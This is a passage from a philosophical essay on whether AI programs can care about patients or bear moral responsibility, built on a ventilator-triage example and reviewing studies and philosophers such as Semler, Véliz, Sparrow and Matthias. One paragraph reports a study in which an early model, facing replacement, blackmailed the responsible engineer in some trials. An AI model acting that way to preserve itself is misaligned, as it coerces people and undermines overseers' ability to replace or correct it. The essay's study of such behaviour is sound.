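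But in many such questions "no" is also the answer that favours doing nothing, so a model might only be inclined to say no. In a further study with 474 people, the researchers therefore varied the wording. Suppose the question is whether to move a ventilator from one patient to another:

| | "Should the staff move it?" | "Should the staff leave it where it is?" |
|---|---|---|
| Favours doing nothing | No | Yes |
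| Favours saying no | No | No |

Most of the models had both an omission bias and a tendency to say no. The people had some omission bias, but no similar tendency to say no. Both biases appeared again when the researchers tested the models and another 491 people on everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The researchers also compared versions of a model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot, and found that this training was the likely source of the biases.

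A model that answers no both to moving the ventilator and to leaving it where it is can't be basing its answers on the facts about the patients. At least in that case, it lacks the ability Hills describes to draw the conclusion from the reason. The models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may do better. The method is still useful, because an inconsistency like this counts against a model whichever answer is right.

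Most dilemmas in such tests also mention little besides the morally relevant facts. Kilov and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave six models vignettes of this kind, and the models generally reasoned better than people without training in ethics. When they mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several of the models did significantly worse than the people. A patient's record is more like the second test, since it might include forty blood results and a nurse's note that the patient had asked several times not to be put on a ventilator.

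Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, propose testing models for moral competence, which they define as the ability to give appropriate answers *because of* the morally relevant considerations. One obstacle is that a model may only be imitating moral reasoning it has seen, which they call the facsimile problem. They suggest testing with cases that are unlikely to be in the training text and that superficially resemble a different moral issue. For example, a man might donate sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. This resembles incest, but the usual objections to incest mostly don't apply. A model that objects to it *as* incest is probably responding to the wording of the case rather than the morally relevant considerations.

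The changed triage case works the same way. The man has the better chance on the ventilator, which is usually a good reason to put him first, but here he is the wrong choice. To find out what a program is responding to, researchers need many pairs of cases like this, along with cases where only superficial details change and the answer should stay the same. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the program cared what happened to the patients.

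### What would show concern

The expression of sorrow in the letter is hardly evidence of concern, since training on condolences would be enough to produce it. A program's behavior when no one has asked for sympathy would be more informative. Suppose it is ranking patients and the woman's oxygen reading suddenly improves while her other readings get worse. A program that only needs a number could use the new one, but a program responding to her condition might tell the staff that the sensor has probably come loose, even if this delayed the ranking that the hospital judged it on.

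A developer could train a program to send such warnings, but parents also train children to notice when other people need help, and nobody concludes that the children's concern is fake. It matters more whether the behaviour depends on some further aim. The staff could find out whether the program still sends warnings when it gains nothing by them and has no sign that anyone is checking. This is hard to arrange if the program can tell a test from an ordinary night, so it is useful to look at what happens inside the network as well.

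In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, looked for patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. They had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and recorded the pattern that went with each. They then checked when the patterns appeared elsewhere. In one test, a user said he had taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the amount to a dangerous dose, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker.

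The patterns also affected what the model did, so they aren't only labels for emotional words. In one test, an early version of the model learned that a company was about to replace it and that the man responsible had an embarrassing secret. It blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. It did so more often when the researchers strengthened the pattern for "desperate", and less often when they strengthened the pattern for "calm".

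This doesn't show that the model was afraid for the man who had taken the pills, and the researchers don't claim that it felt anything. They found that the patterns mostly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the current text, including the emotions of characters in a story. The "afraid" pattern might therefore mean that the model expected a frightened user, or that text about overdoses is usually alarming. Researchers could examine this by comparing an adult with a small child who had taken the same number of pills and so was in more danger. If the pattern followed the danger to the person, they could weaken the pattern and see whether the model became less insistent that someone call an ambulance. If it did, that would be some evidence of a state that responds to another's danger and leads the model to act.

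### Training care into a network

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed since 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people more than itself. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tries to train something like this into a network in a tiny artificial world, where the network plays the child.

In this world a few people, such as Anna and Béla, sometimes get thirsty and ask for water, and the network has two time steps in which to bring it. The network also earns reward from a task of its own. Balogh compares this to a child playing a video game when someone asks for a glass of water. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the network can replace it, which takes a step.

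Balogh first proves that a learner whose goal and inputs don't depend on what happens to other people will learn exactly the same behaviour whether they are helped or harmed. That isn't surprising, but it means care has to come from somewhere other than the learner's own reward. So a separate part of the network learns to give every action a score $g$ between 0 and 1 for how acceptable it is to the person affected. The score takes later steps into account. If the water is poisoned and there are two steps left, continuing the game harms nobody yet but leaves too little time to help safely, so it scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1.

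Another network, the "mother", supervises the learning and later leaves. From then on, the child network may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5, if there are any, and within that limit it does whatever it values most. Balogh shows why a strict limit is needed. Suppose the network instead multiplied the value $x$ of each action by $g$, and that bringing clean water has $x = 3$ and $g = 1$ while the game has $x = 10$ and $g = 0.2$. Then

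$$3 \times 1 = 3 \quad \text{and} \quad 10 \times 0.2 = 2,$$

so the network brings the water. If the game becomes worth 20, it scores 4 and the network lets Anna go thirsty. Under the strict limit, the game is forbidden however much it is worth.

In a second small world, where both words and water could cause harm, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials. The guarantee depends on conditions that Balogh states. The designer must define harm in advance, and the learned scores cover only 27 types of situation. A hospital faces far more types, and the people who run it disagree about some of them.

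It is doubtful that the trained network has moral concern. Its choices depend on what happens to Anna, and no reward can override that, but the part that wants things still wants only the game, and another part forbids it. This is like a boy who puts his game down because he isn't allowed to play while someone is thirsty, whereas moral concern, as defined here, is more like putting it down because she is thirsty. One could answer that a person also consists of parts, and that the network as a whole responds to Anna. Still, people usually want a caring person's wishes to change too, and without the strict limit, this network would have no wish to help Anna beyond the reward it gets for her thanks.

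### Functional concern and felt concern

The word "concern" might mean functional concern or felt concern. A system has functional concern for someone if it keeps track of how she is doing and acts to make things better for her, even when this sets back its other aims, and not as a means to something else. Felt concern is functional concern that is also an experience, so that it feels bad to the system when she suffers. No research so far rules out functional concern in a machine, and Balogh's network has a simple part of it. Whether a machine could have felt concern depends on whether it could feel anything at all, which is unsettled.

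John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn could mean that they lack functional concern or that they lack felt concern. Engineers might one day build a computer with functional concern, but no test of behaviour could show that they had built one that feels concern.

People can also show concern without feeling it, though only for a time. At the end of a fourteen-hour shift, a nurse may feel nothing for her patients and still check each of them carefully, when it would be easy not to. Most people would say that she cares about them, perhaps partly because she felt more that morning and would be upset if the feeling never came back.

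Functional concern probably matters most for the patient that night, because it determines whether anyone notices the loose sensor. Her daughter may want to know whether anyone was sorry when her mother died, and an accurate account of how well the program tracked her mother's condition wouldn't answer that question.

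## What moral responsibility requires, and whether a machine could meet it

Suppose the program had ranked the two patients wrongly. The woman had the better chance, but her record gave an address in a poor part of the city, and the program had been trained on records in which patients from that area did badly. It put her second, and she died. When her daughter finds out, she wants an explanation and an expression of sorrow, but she also wants to know who is to blame, and whether it could be the program.

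The program was responsible for the death in the sense that it caused it in part. With a correct ranking, the woman would have had the ventilator and might well have lived. The virus and the shortage of ventilators were also causes. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, gives the example of a patch of ice that makes a pedestrian slip and hurt their back. The ice caused the injury, but it did nothing wrong. The program caused the death less directly than the ice caused the injury, because the staff acted on the program's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences.

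"Responsible" can also refer to a duty. When the hospital says that the triage team is responsible for ranking patients, it means that the team ought to rank them, before anything has gone wrong. A doctor can fail in this duty without being to blame, for example if the laboratory sent her someone else's results. The hospital gave the program the same job, but having a job isn't enough to create a duty, since an alarm clock has a job and doesn't break an obligation when it fails to ring. To have a duty, the program would presumably have to be able to recognise that it ought to do the job.

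The daughter is asking about responsibility for something already done. The philosophers Gary Watson and David Shoemaker have between them distinguished three senses of such responsibility: attributability, answerability and accountability.

An act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is. A small tip is attributable in this sense to a mean diner, but not to a generous one who misread the bill. The ranking reflected something lasting about the program, which would have marked down anyone from those streets. But a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy also has a lasting fault, and nobody thinks the fault expresses the scale's character. For the ranking to be attributable to it, the program would need something like values. It would have to treat certain things as counting for or against a choice, do so across different tasks, and stand by this when someone pointed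 it out.

Someone is answerable for an act if others can appropriately ask her to justify it. If the program's letter mentions only the woman's lungs and kidneys when her address made the difference, it looks like a justification but doesn't give the program's real reason. Doctors leave out their real reasons too, sometimes without knowing it. Being answerable also involves being able to see that a reason was bad and to decide differently because of that. If the daughter objects that an address isn't evidence about a person's kidneys, a language model will probably agree and may change the ranking, but the objection is less likely to change the rankings it makes tomorrow.

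Someone is accountable if it is fitting for others to blame or punish her. In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson suggested that resentment is a response to the ill will or lack of regard that people show us. If a doctor had let the address count, the daughter could resent the doctor for giving her mother less consideration than she was due. It is harder to resent a program for this if it was never able to show regard for anyone.

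### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually hold that being responsible for an act requires knowledge and control. To meet the knowledge condition, a person has to be aware of what she is doing and why it matters morally. In Semler's example, a man reads a book he finds on a table, and it is someone's diary. For him to be blameworthy, he might need to know that the diary is private and that reading it without permission is wrong.

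The program may have had no record that it was using the address. People are often unaware of their biases too, but others still blame them if they could have checked. So it matters whether the program could have checked, for instance by swapping the two addresses and ranking the patients again.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave perhaps the best-known account of control in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. It draws on a type of case that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In one such case, Jones decides to shoot Smith and does so. He doesn't know that a neurosurgeon has put a device in his brain that would have made him shoot if he had begun to waver. He never wavers, so the device does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems fully responsible. Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility depends on the mechanism that actually produced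 the act, in this case Jones's own deliberation, and not on whether he had an alternative.

They require this mechanism to respond to reasons. Call the mechanism $M$, and let $W$ be all the situations in which $M$ operates and there is enough reason to do something else. $M$ has to be receptive, meaning that across $W$ it recognises such reasons in a pattern that makes sense, and that some of them are moral reasons. A program that moved a patient down the list when her chance of survival fell to 30 percent, but not when it fell to 20, would fail this test. $M$ also has to be reactive, for which a single situation is enough:

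$$\exists w \in W \text{ in which the agent, using } M, \text{ does otherwise for that reason}$$

The triage program is reactive in this minimal sense if it would have put the woman first had the man's heart been failing. Fischer and Ravizza require only this because they think a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man whose fear of going outdoors is so strong that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. The man could escape a fire, but that doesn't show that he could have gone out to post a letter.

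Their assumption is even harder to accept for neural networks. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as running many mechanisms of uneven quality side by side. A model that reacts well to news of a failing heart may therefore not react at all to the thought that a score is unfair. So it seems reasonable to require evidence that a machine reacts to a wide range of reasons, including moral ones.

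### Whose values are they?

Fischer and Ravizza also require the mechanism to be the agent's own. If someone secretly implanted a new way of making decisions in a doctor, it might respond well to reasons, but her decisions wouldn't seem to be hers. On their account, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This involves seeing that their choices affect the world and accepting that others can fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Both beliefs must rest on the right sort of evidence.

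Training the triage program to end every letter with "I take full responsibility for this ranking" wouldn't be enough to make it responsible, because it would write that whatever the evidence. Children start out in a somewhat similar position. Parents tell a three-year-old off for pulling the cat's tail before he can be to blame for it. But the cat also scratches him, and his sister stops playing with him when he cheats. Over the years he gets plenty of evidence that he makes these things happen and that people's reactions to him are sometimes fair. A program that starts afresh with every pair of patients can't get similar evidence, but a program could in principle get it if it remembered its rankings, found out what happened to the patients and heard from people who thought it had been unfair.

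Even then, many people would say that the program's values really belong to the developers who trained them in. Mele has an example that seems to support this. Ann is a devoted, hard-working philosopher, and her dean secretly has brainwashers give an easy-going colleague, Beth, the same values overnight. Beth now works as hard as Ann, but her devotion doesn't seem to be her own. One explanation is that the brainwashers wiped out the values she had and bypassed her ability to assess new ones. A network at the start of training has no values to wipe out and no such ability to bypass, which makes it more like a newborn baby than like Beth. (Retraining a finished model might be more like brainwashing, if the model had values.)

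Derk Pereboom extends the comparison to four men who commit the same murder for the same selfish reasons. Neuroscientists control the first man moment by moment and programmed the second at the start of his life. A strict community trained the third when he was a child. The fourth is an ordinary man in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Pereboom finds no difference that would make only the fourth man responsible, so he concludes that none of them is. If he is right, training does prevent a program from being responsible, but no one else is responsible either.

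Nobody chooses their first values, so anyone who thinks that people are sometimes responsible can't exclude a program just because its values came from outside. A better contrast is how much control others have over those values later. A teenager can reject her parents' religion, and they can't alter her brain to restore her belief. Developers can test many versions of a model, keep the one that answers as they want, and retrain it if it begins to disagree with them. A program under that much control might own its values only in the doubtful way that someone raised in a cult does.

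### Floridi and Sanders on agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a program can be a moral agent without having a mind at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable.
2. An agent is a moral agent if what it does can cause moral good or evil.
3. Some programs are agents, and what they do can cause moral good or evil.
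4. So some programs are moral agents.

A machine table can be used to explain the three features. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings affect each other, as when inputs change its state and its outputs change what people do. It is autonomous if it can also change state without an input, for example by marking a patient's assessment as out of date after six hours. It is adaptable if it can change the rules in the table, perhaps by giving kidney function more weight after several deaths. Whether a system has these features depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning which of its properties one chooses to describe. For example, the program appears to learn if one describes its rankings, but not if one describes only its circuits, which follow fixed physical laws.

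Floridi and Sanders don't claim that such a program is responsible. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, quotes them as saying that an agent is accountable for a good or evil if it is the source of it, but that responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Their sense of "accountable" is much weaker than Watson's. Their example is Oedipus, who they say was the source of an evil but not responsible for it, because he didn't know that the man he killed was his father.

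This approach is useful after a death because people can find and stop the part of a system that went wrong without deciding whether it has a mind. Floridi and Sanders suggested that people could modify an immoral program, isolate it or delete it without a backup. But their definition also seems to cover an email filter that learns from its mistakes and hides a message calling someone in for urgent surgery. Engineers would fix the filter, and it isn't clear what calling it a moral agent would add.

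Véliz objects that identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as a fitting target of praise and blame. Floridi and Sanders could answer that Oedipus is a counterexample. But Semler points out that Oedipus plausibly had the capacity to be responsible. If so, he was a responsible agent with an excuse, and his case doesn't show that something without a mind could be a moral agent.

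### Véliz on feeling

Véliz imagines moral zombies, creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. They give to charity, threaten people and cry at sad films. She argues that they couldn't be moral agents, and that algorithms, which already do some of what people do without feeling anything, can't be either:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
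3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. Algorithms can't feel pleasure or pain.
5. So algorithms aren't moral agents.

Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. According to Véliz, the person's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help, because the robot doesn't know how aching arms feel and has no desire to relieve them. She also describes algorithms that find poor people so that colleges can sell them diplomas worth little or nothing. Such an algorithm can't decide that this is wrong and look for more ethical work.

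Part of Véliz's argument is out of date. She wrote that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it, but people now argue with chatbots every day and sometimes get them to change their answers. Véliz could say that an argument is just another input to the model, but a friend's words are also an input to the person who hears them. She adds that algorithms couldn't have acted otherwise, given their design and input. The case of Jones gives some reason to doubt that this matters.

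The most disputed premise is that only a being with feelings can value things. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that four abilities that moral agency seems to require are possible without experience: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons, and moral understanding. A woman can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take her passport there for that reason, without the belief feeling like anything. She can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. A machine with such states could believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad, which Semler thinks is enough for it to know its obligations.

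These examples show that conscious people have some beliefs and desires that involve no feeling, but not that a being could have *only* beliefs and desires of that kind. Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only because it could become conscious, and the woman could call Switzerland to mind at any time. Functionalists will agree with Semler here, since for them a belief is any state that functions as one.

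Semler also argues that someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters morally that another person is one. But Véliz allows for this, since she thinks that someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour if they know what some pain is like. So the refugee example doesn't show what a being that had never felt anything could understand.

Véliz also makes the practical argument that if people treat programs as moral agents, those who design and sell them will escape blame. That might well happen, and the risk is a good reason to be careful about calling programs moral agents, but it isn't evidence that they aren't.

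### Sparrow on punishment and moral authority

In a 2007 paper on autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argued that holding someone responsible means regarding them as open to blame and punishment. He thought that only something that can suffer can be punished, and that machines can't suffer. Véliz similarly says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging". Developers give programs numerical penalties in training, but these only change what the program will do next, and developers don't have to think the program deserves them.

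Semler suggests that having desires might be enough to make something punishable, even on views that say wrongdoers deserve to suffer. If the triage program wanted to go on ranking patients, the hospital could punish it by taking the job away. But a chess program wants to win in some thin sense, and beating it isn't punishment. The frustrated desire would probably have to matter to the program, and it is unsettled whether a program can have stakes of this kind.

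One can also deny that blame requires punishment. A murderer who died in his sleep is still to blame, though nobody can punish him now. Sparrow could reply that the murderer was at least the sort of being that people could have punished. Even if that is right, it would count only against holding a machine that can't suffer accountable. The machine might still be answerable, since it might be fitting for the daughter to ask it to justify its ranking.

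Sparrow later argued, on different grounds, that machines can't be moral at all. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, so nobody else can solve it for her the way they could solve a sum. He also thinks the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. When an old nurse tells a family it is time to stop treatment, they may listen because she has sat with many dying people. A program could say the same words without having lived such a life.

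This seems true of some moral advice. But the claim that a patient's address is no reason to deny them a ventilator has the same force whoever makes it, even a child or a hypocrite. A doctor in her first week on the ward may have no wisdom about dying and still be to blame for letting patients' addresses affect who gets a ventilator.

Sparrow's argument is more convincing about what people want after a wrong. The daughter may want whoever wronged her mother to understand what they did and feel remorse. If the program wrote that it was deeply sorry and then handled the next two records exactly as before, she would probably feel she had got nothing.

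### Semler on wrongdoing without blame

Semler distinguishes two types of moral agent. A deontic moral agent can do wrong, while a responsible moral agent can also deserve blame for it. A deontic agent must have moral concepts and be able to act intentionally. A responsible agent must also respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

One of Semler's examples of a being that is only a deontic agent is Lennie in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*. Lennie has a serious cognitive impairment and kills animals, and eventually a woman, without meaning to. He has some idea that he has done something wrong. Semler concludes that Lennie's acts are wrong but that he isn't accountable for them.

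The argument for this middle category starts from excuses. If someone forces a man to steal a colleague's dog, the theft is still wrong, though he isn't to blame. Semler infers that there could be beings who can do wrong but are never to blame for it. Semler also argues that people who call a child's act wrong aren't only trying to teach the child, since they say the same about invented children, whom nobody can teach.

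One weakness of Semler's account is that it treats the ability to do wrong as all or nothing, although blame comes in degrees. Children presumably acquire moral concepts gradually, as they do the concept of death, and it would be strange if a toddler's shove could not be wrong one day but could be the next. Semler does accept that the boundary is vague.

According to Semler, today's AI systems aren't moral agents of either type, because they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. On this view, ranking the woman by her address was a bad event, and any wrong was done by people. Someone who counts Othello-GPT's internal board as something like a belief about the game will be less sure that today's systems lack mental states. Semler sees no obstacle in principle to later machines becoming responsible moral agents, even without consciousness.

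### Haugeland's reversal

It is natural to think that understanding comes first, and that a being can be responsible only once it understands enough. John Haugeland thought that understanding anything already depends on being able to take responsibility. Haugeland and Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview from 2006, discuss his argument, which is roughly this:

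1. A thought is about something only if the thing itself can make the thought wrong.
2. This requires someone who notices when thoughts and observations conflict and insists on resolving the conflict.
3. To insist on this is to take responsibility for getting things right.
4. So nothing can have thoughts of its own about the world without the ability to take responsibility.

Haugeland's main example is science. The laws of a good theory rule out many results that an experiment could give, so scientists who care about the theory have to respond when one of these results turns up. Usually they find the problem and fix it. When they can't, they have to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory, which Haugeland considered a deeper kind of responsibility. In a hospital, the ordinary kind might mean refusing to accept an oxygen reading that doesn't fit how the patient looks, and the deeper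 kind might mean admitting after a bad month that the scoring system itself is wrong.

Haugeland was confident that computers can't do this. People can distinguish what they ought to do from what they are told to do, and can refuse, whereas a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. Epoché Magazine's *Heidegger's Bots* (2023) links his idea to mortality, on the grounds that people have to get things right because their mistakes can kill them, while a computer doesn't care where its next hour of electricity comes from.

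But a person can refuse an order even though their brain can't disobey the laws of chemistry either. Haugeland dismissed as absurd the suggestion that someone who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule, but calling it absurd isn't much of an argument.

Small children are a bigger problem for Haugeland. When Carey's daughter Eliza said at three that she would never see her grandfather again, she was surely thinking about her grandfather, though she was too young to take responsibility for any theory. Haugeland could say that only some people in a community need to be able to take such responsibility, and that children's thoughts depend on theirs. But a language model trained on the community's writing might then have thoughts about the world that depend on those people in the same way.

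Even if Haugeland is right, taking responsibility for accuracy isn't the same as being morally responsible, since a poisoner can be very conscientious about the dose. Haugeland's argument would still change the question of whether a computer could understand death, because on his view a program that didn't care whether it was right about the woman's death couldn't understand it.

### Does responsibility for killing require understanding death?

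A four-year-old pushes his baby brother into a pond, and the baby drowns. The boy knows he isn't allowed to push, but he thinks being dead is like being asleep. He is answerable for the push in the limited way four-year-olds are, since his mother can ask why he did it and he can say the baby took his truck. But it wouldn't be fitting to blame him for *killing* his brother, because he doesn't know what killing is.

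A girl of ten who does the same thing, and knows that death is final, has much more to answer for. The killing might also be partly attributable to her, if it came from a settled hatred of the baby. Most people would still hold her less accountable than an adult, because her self-control and her grasp of moral reasons are still developing. Understanding death therefore seems necessary for being responsible for a killing as a killing, though it isn't sufficient.

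Moral responsibility for killing may require only the minimal concept of death. Someone who killed a person while believing that the dead wake up after a week might be guilty of a serious assault, but not of murder as others understand it. The killer does not seem to need to be mortal, because an immortal woman who poisoned a man, knowing that he would never live again, would be a murderer. The killer also does not have to be thinking about death at the time. A driver who kills someone while reading a text message is to blame partly because she could have thought about it.

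A psychopath who kills for money knows that his victim won't come back, and probably knows that other people call the killing wrong. The killing is attributable to him because it expresses how little he cares about other people. He is answerable to some extent, because he can say why he did it, though he may not see what was wrong with his reason. Philosophers disagree about whether he is accountable. Semler thinks it plausible that psychopaths can do wrong without being to blame for it, but allows that they might just be bad moral agents who understand morality and don't act on it.

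Levy argues that psychopaths deserve less blame because they can't fully understand what it means to harm a person. To harm someone *as a person*, he thinks, one has to understand what a person is, including that a person has a past and plans for the future. Psychopaths seem to be poor at imagining even their own past and future. On this view, a psychopath who kills can't fully intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer.

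If Levy is right, being fully to blame for a killing takes more than the minimal concept of death. But the argument applies only to a killer who can't understand what a person is. If it also applied to a killer who refuses to think about it, cruel people would have an excuse for being cruel.

Corporations look like a counterexample, since they seem to be responsible for deaths without understanding anything themselves. Suppose one engineer at a company knows that a valve sticks in the cold, another knows that hospitals use the valve in ventilators, and nobody connects these facts until patients die. The failure is attributable to the company if the failure reflects how the company works, for instance if managers got rid of people who asked questions. The company is also answerable, because its directors can give its reasons and change its policies. A court can fine it, which is accountability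 of a sort, although shareholders and staff bear the loss.

Semler points out that many philosophers who count corporations as moral agents don't think corporations are conscious. But a corporation consists largely of people who know what death is, and any of them could have explained to the directors why a stuck valve was dangerous. If all these people disappeared and only the files and software remained, there would probably be nothing left to hold responsible. So the comparison supports holding a hospital responsible for how it uses a program more than it supports holding the program responsible.

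A future program might do better than the four-year-old. If it had the concept of death, gave its real reasons and corrected bad ones in later cases, it could be answerable for its rankings. If it also had lasting values of its own, the rankings could be attributable to it. It still might not be accountable, because blame may require the ability to feel.

### Whether a machine that can be blamed can be wronged

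The common view is that every moral agent is also a moral patient, something that can be wronged, though not the reverse. This follows if blame requires the ability to suffer, because people could wrong any machine that can suffer, for example by making it suffer for no reason. Sparrow accepted something like this. He thought that if robots could ever be responsible for what they did in a war, sending them would be as troubling as sending human soldiers.

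On Semler's account, a being could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Suppose that a machine without consciousness is a responsible moral agent, and that only conscious beings can be moral patients, as Semler assumes for the sake of argument. The machine could then wrong people but couldn't be wronged by them. It would have to sacrifice itself to prevent even a minor violation of someone's rights.

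Semler doesn't think such a machine should take over every role, even if its moral judgement were as good as a person's. It could work as a mechanic and decide whose car to repair first. But a commander who sends a soldier on a mission that may kill her also has a relationship with her, and Semler thinks a machine that can't feel or be wronged couldn't fully take part in that relationship.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine with a sense of justice and a conception of the good would be a person with valid claims on others, even if it felt nothing. They would therefore object to treating the machine as something that nobody can wrong. Its claims might differ a lot from a human's, because it would exist under such different conditions.

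Being open to blame may also give a machine at least one moral claim, the claim not to be blamed unfairly. If people can blame a machine fairly, they can also blame it unfairly, for example for a ranking that another program made. Unfair blame normally wrongs the person blamed. Semler could say that unfairly blaming a machine that has no interests is only a mistake, like blaming a thermometer for the cold. But unlike a thermometer, a machine that was a responsible moral agent could understand the accusation, point out that it was false and ask people to withdraw it. If they refused, it would seem to have a legitimate complaint.

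## Who answers when a machine causes a death

If it makes no sense to blame the triage program, the daughter will turn to the people who made it and put it to use. A developer trained it on the records that led it to mark her mother down for her address, the hospital bought it, and a doctor connected the man it had ranked first. Each may have a defence. If all the defences are good, the death leaves a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to answer for a harm but no one fittingly can.

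### The argument for a gap

The term comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which describes how people usually assign responsibility for machines. Someone who uses a machine as the manual describes is responsible for the results, but if the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. This seems fair because a user who knows what a machine will do can control it.

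Matthias thought that machines that learn don't fit this arrangement. In one of his examples, the lifts in an office tower keep adjusting to the building's traffic. One day they leave an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. It wasn't exactly a fault either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

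In the main example of Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Together the two papers suggest this argument:

1. The makers of a learning machine can't foresee what it will do in a particular case, so it is unfair to blame them.
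2. The users don't control what it does, so it is unfair to blame them.
3. The machine isn't a fitting target of blame.
4. Someone ought to answer for the death.
5. So someone ought to answer for the death and no one fittingly can.

Sparrow argues that someone ought to answer for a death in war because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. He also says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. He concludes that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks societies can't do without learning machines, so he concludes that morality and law have to change instead.

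Sparrow argued that the machine can't be held responsible because it can't suffer. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the resulting case against military robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap and describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technologies. People already argue with chatbots and correct them, but this is far from blaming them for a death.

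### What the maker could foresee

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, argues that it is enough to know what kinds of harm can happen. The owner of a self-driving car, for example, doesn't know when or where it will have an accident, but does know that such cars can hit cyclists. No developer could have predicted that this woman would die on this night, but that standard doesn't require them to.

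A developer can often know more than the kind. If the program puts the wrong patient first in 1 percent of cases, its errors are independent, and the hospital uses it 300 times, the chance of at least one wrong ranking is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

Matthias dismissed statistics like this in a footnote, because a good average doesn't guarantee that a machine won't make an error. That is true, but it still matters if someone releases a program expecting it to misrank about three patients. Drug companies are in the same position with rare side effects, and they are still expected to justify selling the drug.

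Matthias also wrote that nobody can look at the information stored inside a neural network. That was roughly right in 2004, but researchers have since read the positions of discs from inside Othello-GPT. In the triage case, the developer didn't need to look inside, because swapping the two patients' addresses would have exposed the problem. As these methods improve, developers can be at fault for missing more problems.

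Sparrow also compares the programmers of an autonomous machine to parents, who aren't responsible for what their children do after leaving home. But unlike parents, programmers can test many versions and release the one they like best. He is more convincing when he says that makers who clearly warn buyers about a weakness pass some of the responsibility on to those buyers.

The handbook chapter accepts that there could still be a responsibility gap where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm. Matthias's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child, is a poor example of this. The galloping may have been a surprise, but people could have foreseen that a fast-moving toy might knock over a child. Unforeseeable kinds of harm probably do occur, but usually only the first case is unforeseeable, because afterwards everybody knows that it can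 happen.

### What the user controlled

Suppose a driver with epilepsy knows he might have a seizure, drives anyway and hits a cyclist during one. He couldn't control the car at that moment, but according to the chapter, he is still responsible because he knowingly took the risk. The same reasoning is applied there to a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon.

The chapter and Sparrow both discuss an officer who gives a gun to a child, who then kills civilians, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sparrow thinks the child understands too little to be to blame but acts too independently for the officer to be in control, so he doubts that anyone is fully responsible. He expects robots to fall between tools and moral agents in the same way. The chapter takes it as obvious that the officer is responsible and infers that a robot's commander would be too.

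Most people would probably agree with the chapter about the officer. The hospital's case is different because it may have been right to use its program, whereas arming a child is wrong even if he never fires, and the driver with epilepsy could have taken a bus. If exhausted doctors would have misranked 3 percent of the pairs, they would have made about nine mistakes in 300 cases, and the program made three. A hospital that knew this, tested the program properly and went ahead did nothing wrong, so it is hard to blame it for the three mistakes. The reply about risk therefore shows that reckless users are to blame, which few people doubted, but it doesn't resolve the harder case in which the machine was worth using and someone still died because of it.

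One could instead require a person to approve every decision. Sparrow replied that in some kinds of combat there won't be time, and that a pilot who fires because a computer has labelled a plane as hostile relies on the computer for the crucial judgment. The doctor in the triage case was in much the same position, since she could have overruled the ranking but had little other information. The handbook chapter agrees that a soldier who fires because of a drone's faulty information is less responsible than one who misuses a pistol, but still partly responsible.

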